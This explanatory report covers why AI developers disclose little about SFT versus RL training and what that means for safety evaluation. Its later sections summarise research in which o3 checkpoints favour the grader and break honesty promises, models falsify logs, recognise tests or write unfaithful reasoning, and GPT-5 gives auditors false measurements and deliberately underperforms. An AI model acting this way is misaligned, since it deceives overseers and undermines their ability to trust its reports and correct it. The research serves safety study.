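The cost could be far higher for the newest closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much computing power they use for RL. If a developer spent as much on RL as on pretraining, repeating RL once would raise the total training cost by half. Developers can reduce the cost by testing on a smaller model, as DeepSeek did for its language reward, but then they have to assume the result holds at full size.

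The cost of computing power is a good explanation for missing ablations, but it doesn't explain other gaps well. A developer already knows how many SFT examples it used. It has usually saved the model between stages, and testing a saved model takes much less computing power than training one. Türkoğlu points out that developers could at least state in a report that nobody tested a claim. Doing so takes no computing power, though it makes the claim look weaker.

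### When "no SFT" is literally true

Some gaps may come from how developers divide training into stages. If a developer puts reasoning traces into mid-training, as the Olmo 3 team did, and then goes straight to RL, it can accurately report that its model had no SFT.

This can also happen by accident. Science News notes that some of the AI-written text in the data for R1-Zero's base model may have come from the models of OpenAI or other companies. A developer that doesn't know how many reasoning traces its web data contains can't report the number.

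None of the developers of the seven models compared earlier says that its finished reasoning model had no SFT, so there is no sign that any of them is hiding SFT by calling it something else. A developer can also remove the ambiguity by describing its mid-training data, as the Allen Institute does. The unclear boundary between mid-training and SFT makes short reports misleading, but it doesn't prevent developers from writing more detailed ones.

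### RL makes a better story

SFT on worked solutions was already routine when reasoning models appeared, while RL with verifiable rewards seemed new. A model that teaches itself to check its work is also more interesting than one that copies examples. Türkoğlu suggests that incentives affect technical reports, because a named innovation gives a developer something to announce. The study didn't measure incentives, so this too is conjecture.

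The title of DeepSeek's Nature paper credits RL with R1's reasoning, and most of the detail about SFT is in the supplement. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also credits RL and doesn't mention SFT.

Anthropic is an exception because it doesn't seem to be promoting RL. Its training summary for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions neither SFT nor RL. Incentives can explain which stage gets more attention, but not why companies such as OpenAI and Google give no figures even for RL.

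### What do the disclosure laws require?

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" that covers twelve categories. According to Orr, these include the types of data, how the developer obtained and cleaned it, and whether it includes copyrighted, private or synthetic material. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content.

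Both laws apply to SFT traces to some extent, because traces written by a model are synthetic data. But a developer can disclose that it used synthetic data without saying whether it did so in mid-training, SFT or RL. Neither law requires developers to disclose the order of the stages, the number of SFT examples or the scores between stages.

These laws are about datasets, so they fit RL especially badly. A developer may have a list of RL problems to describe, but the reward and the number of attempts aren't data in the usual sense. The model also writes most of the text it trains on during RL, and it isn't obvious whether a developer should count that text as synthetic training data.

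Developers have complied in very general terms. OpenAI's California disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labelers and users. Orr compares such statements to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater".

Developers have disclosed quite different amounts of detail under the EU law. OpenAI named the GPT models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, but Google did not name any models as a source of Gemma 4's post-training data.

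xAI has challenged the California law in court. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. A win for xAI could remove even the general statements that developers publish now.

Stricter rules about data might not do much to show what SFT and RL each contribute. Orr argues that a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them. It also doesn't show how the data affected the model. A reader with all 800,000 examples from R1's second SFT stage would still need the scores from before and after that stage to judge its effect.

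### What has led developers to publish more?

The fullest accounts came from developers that had some reason to publish more than the law required. Peer review is the clearest example. Nature's reviewers asked DeepSeek for details missing from its preprint, and one of them, Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". But peer review works only when a company submits a paper, which Science News calls a rarity for an AI company. It is also slow, since the Nature paper appeared eight months after R1.

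A developer's mission also affects how much it discloses. The Allen Institute is a nonprofit that builds models for other researchers to study, so keeping the training data secret would defeat much of its purpose.

Competition for users gives developers of open models a weaker reason to publish details. A developer that wants others to build on its model benefits from explaining how the model works, which may partly account for Nvidia's detailed papers. But Google said little about Gemma 4's post-training, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Most users of an open-weight model need the weights and instructions for running it, but not its training history.

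Developers can compromise between secrecy and publication by giving outside reviewers private access. Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and other internal data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR was then able to disagree publicly with part of Anthropic's assessment and describe every redaction that affected its conclusions.

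Redactions don't always remove so much, either. METR had examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A developer could let a reviewer examine its SFT data and checkpoint scores on similar terms, though readers would have to trust the reviewer.

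### The case against fuller disclosure

The strongest reason for withholding details is that a training recipe can't be taken back once it is published. Anyone can use it, including developers who take fewer precautions. A company also has less reason to pay for expensive experiments if its rivals get the results for free.

More information isn't always more useful, either. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide who a report is for and include what would affect those readers' decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope. By this standard, a researcher choosing between SFT and RL needs the scores after each stage, but most customers and investors don't.

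A detailed account can also be misleading. Orr warns that documentation often turns a messy process into a neat story after the fact. A report that lists four stages may leave out abandoned runs, merged models and a checkpoint that the team chose because it happened to score well.

These objections are stronger for some details than for others. A rival would gain very little from learning that a model had an SFT stage, how many examples it used and what kind of model wrote them, because DeepSeek and the Allen Institute have already published complete sequences of stages. The selected problems, the traces and the reward design would help much more, and a company has a reasonable case for keeping them private.

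It is harder to judge whether developers should publish scores after each stage. These scores would be the most useful addition for outside researchers, but rivals could also use them to see where extra computing power brings the largest gains. A developer that withholds them could still say so in the report, as Türkoğlu proposes for other training details, so that readers know the scores are missing by choice.

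## What does the missing information mean for judging a model's safety?

Safety evaluators and regulators often have to judge a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. If they find a bad behavior, the right remedy depends on where it came from. If the model learned it from SFT demonstrations, the developer can search the data for those examples and remove them. If RL rewarded it, the demonstrations may contain no bad examples, so the developer has to compare the attempts that scored well with those that scored badly and correct the reward.

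OpenAI had to trace a harmless habit in this way. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". When OpenAI compared outputs from RL, it found that the reward for this personality favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

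That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to ordinary answers too. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. SFT probably helped spread the habit, because OpenAI reuses models' own outputs as demonstrations and found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. OpenAI therefore had to filter the training data as well as remove the reward.

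An outsider could have counted the goblins, but finding their source required access to RL outputs, reward scores and SFT data. The post also confirms in passing that GPT-5.5 had SFT data, which is more than the training section of GPT-6 Astra's system card discloses.

More serious behavioral problems can come from either stage. SFT on long math traces weakened refusals in Ren and colleagues' experiments, and RL can train a model to produce whatever its grader rewards.

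### Good chess moves with unrelated reasoning

One way to oversee a reasoning model is to read its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than watching only what the model does. But it works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches the model's answer.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found that this can depend on the SFT data. They taught chess to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started so badly that only 8% of its proposed moves were legal. They compared two main kinds of SFT data, both produced with a chess engine:

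- Best-move data gave a position and the single best move, with no reasoning.
- Best-line data gave a position, the next four to six moves by the two players, and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation.

In the largest runs, the team mixed each kind with some other data and trained on 60 million tokens. Both models then went through the same RL on about 16,000 problems, with a reward that depended on the answer, not the quality of the reasoning. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. The table gives the average of those three scores. Each test used 400 problems.

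| Measure | Best-move SFT | Best-line SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, after RL | 98% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves, after RL (1 is the best move, 0 the worst) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Finding the best of five moves, after RL | 60% | 57% |
| Finding the worst of five moves, after RL | 58% | 62% |
| Reasoning quality, before RL | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning quality, after RL | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The best-move model played slightly better, but its reasoning score fell by more than half during RL. One trace discussed moving the king to f2 and making more use of the rooks, but the model then played b2b3, which did not appear in the trace. The judge gave that trace 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. The best-line model's reasoning stayed largely faithful.

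Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that best-move training produced a model that could choose a good move without putting its reasons into words. Its written reasoning may then have been an attempt to justify a move it had "already decided". RL did not push the model to change, because a good move earned the same reward either way. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar effect in simulations, where RL can amplify whichever of two equally rewarded methods the model starts with.

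The two models had almost the same reasoning scores before RL and similar chess scores after it. An evaluator who checked only those scores would have missed the problem. Knowing that both models had SFT followed by RL wouldn't have helped, because the models differed in the content of their SFT data.

However, in a smaller experiment with 15 million tokens of SFT, the reasoning score of a model trained only on best-line data also fell during RL, from 4.2 to 2.4. Best-line data may therefore protect the reasoning only when there is enough of it. In a third large run, a model trained on best-move data and then best-line data played best overall and still scored 4.8 for reasoning.

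The study also used only one base model, and the judge was imperfect. The judge's faithfulness scores correlated at 0.68 with one author's ratings and 0.43 with another's. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), which also uses chess, has a more objective check. It measures how often the model's final move is the one with the highest chance of winning according to the model's own reasoning.

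### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

Even faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee good motives. During RL, a grader scores the model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developer intends, or whatever the grader seems to reward. These two tendencies look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then uses the quotation marks that the grader preferred in its documents, the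 model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

The team applied this method to four checkpoints from one of o3's RL runs, before any safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The checkpoints' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

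In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed their positions. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
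|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the grader supposedly rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the tendency grew during that RL run, but it doesn't show that only RL can cause it. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train a version of gpt-oss-120b to please graders. On short Python tasks, the model's choice of code style shifted 81 percentage points toward the grader's preference when the documents put that preference in conflict with users'. An evaluator who found this tendency in a finished model therefore couldn't tell from the test alone which stage had produced it.

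The o3 study also had no checkpoint from before RL, so it can't show how much of the tendency was already there. It covers one run and mostly short coding tasks. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

#### What access the study needed

For this work, the team needed unreleased checkpoints and permission to change their weights, which even a more detailed technical report would not have provided. The tests of coding style alone took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, 144 in total. A co-author at OpenAI did most of the training.

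Outsiders can run the same test on open-weight models, as the team did with gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, but without earlier checkpoints they can't see when a tendency appeared. In a shorter post about the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team argues that developers should look for this problem during training, not only after deployment.

### What can an overseer learn from a model's reasoning?

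Suppose a model writes "Wait, I made a mistake" and then corrects itself. How strongly this suggests careful checking depends on how the model learned to write such corrections.

| Origin of the text | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model imitated it in SFT | It may be only a style, even if the model uses it in the right places |
| It became more common in RL that rewarded only correct answers | It probably helped, or at least appeared often in successful attempts |
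| A grader read the reasoning and rewarded it | The model may have learned to write what the grader liked |

Many models have more than one of these influences. For example, DeepSeek put R1's first-person style into the SFT data, and RL then rewarded attempts in that style. To separate the influences, an overseer would want to know how often such phrases appeared before SFT, after SFT and after RL, and whether the reward depended on the reasoning. Even then, the overseer would need to change or remove a correction to find out whether it affected the answer.

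Developers don't always know whether a grader has read the reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research organization Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and published an investigation that found no sign of serious harm.

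OpenAI let Redwood Research comment on a draft of that investigation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI but points out that an important figure is missing, the total amount of RL, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, but a small share of a huge run could exceed all the RL in most published experiments on this problem. Judging the model's safety therefore depends partly on a figure that developers routinely leave out of technical reports.

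The source of the SFT data matters for the same reason. The review notes that OpenAI sometimes uses earlier models' outputs for SFT, so a new model could learn misleading reasoning from an old one even if no grader read the new model's reasoning.

#### When suspicious reasoning disappears

Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe another problem in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. During a part of o3's RL that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety tasks, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

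In a test where the model could falsify logs, the share of attempts with reasoning about grading or oversight had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3. The share with bad actions, such as falsifying the logs, had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7%.

The drop in bad actions is clearly good news, but the drop in suspicious reasoning is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. An evaluator who saw only the released model would have seen two reassuring numbers and had little reason to ask whether the model still thought about oversight.

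### Can evaluators manage without the training history?

A safety assessment can reasonably concentrate on the finished model, because people use that model and not its earlier checkpoints, and a dangerous action does the same harm whichever training stage taught it. Later training can also remove a problem that an earlier stage caused, so a worrying history doesn't prove that the released model is unsafe.

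Tests of finished models do find serious problems. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises and deliberately did badly on tests, though it showed deceptive tendencies less often than o3. None of these findings depends on how OpenAI divided the training between SFT and RL. More outsiders can also test reasoning now that *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has released most of OpenAI's datasets for measuring how well a model's reasoning reveals misbehavior.

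A developer may be able to reduce a problem without knowing its cause. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training data and lasted when testers tried to undermine them.

Evaluators can sometimes recover part of a model's training history from the model itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in the network's internal activity. But finding these signs requires access to that activity, which the developers of closed models rarely give. The signs may also be fainter when the SFT dataset is large and varied.

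The main weakness of testing only the finished model is that it may behave well because it recognizes the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this. A good score is then weak evidence of how the model would behave when nobody is checking.

Evaluators can also get a model's training history in confidence, though the developer may redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Apollo's work on o3 shows how much such access can reveal. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding details to its post, but the post still relied on some evidence that OpenAI didn't share. Redwood's reviewer found the post reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who assumes the company reports selectively.

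Thorough tests of a model are probably more useful for deciding whether to release it than an account of its training. The training history matters most when the tests look good and evaluators have to decide how far to trust the results. Evaluators would learn little from the number of SFT examples, and much more from access to checkpoints, the source of the SFT traces, and a record of whether any reward depended on the reasoning. None of these studies tested whether this information helps evaluators make better decisions.
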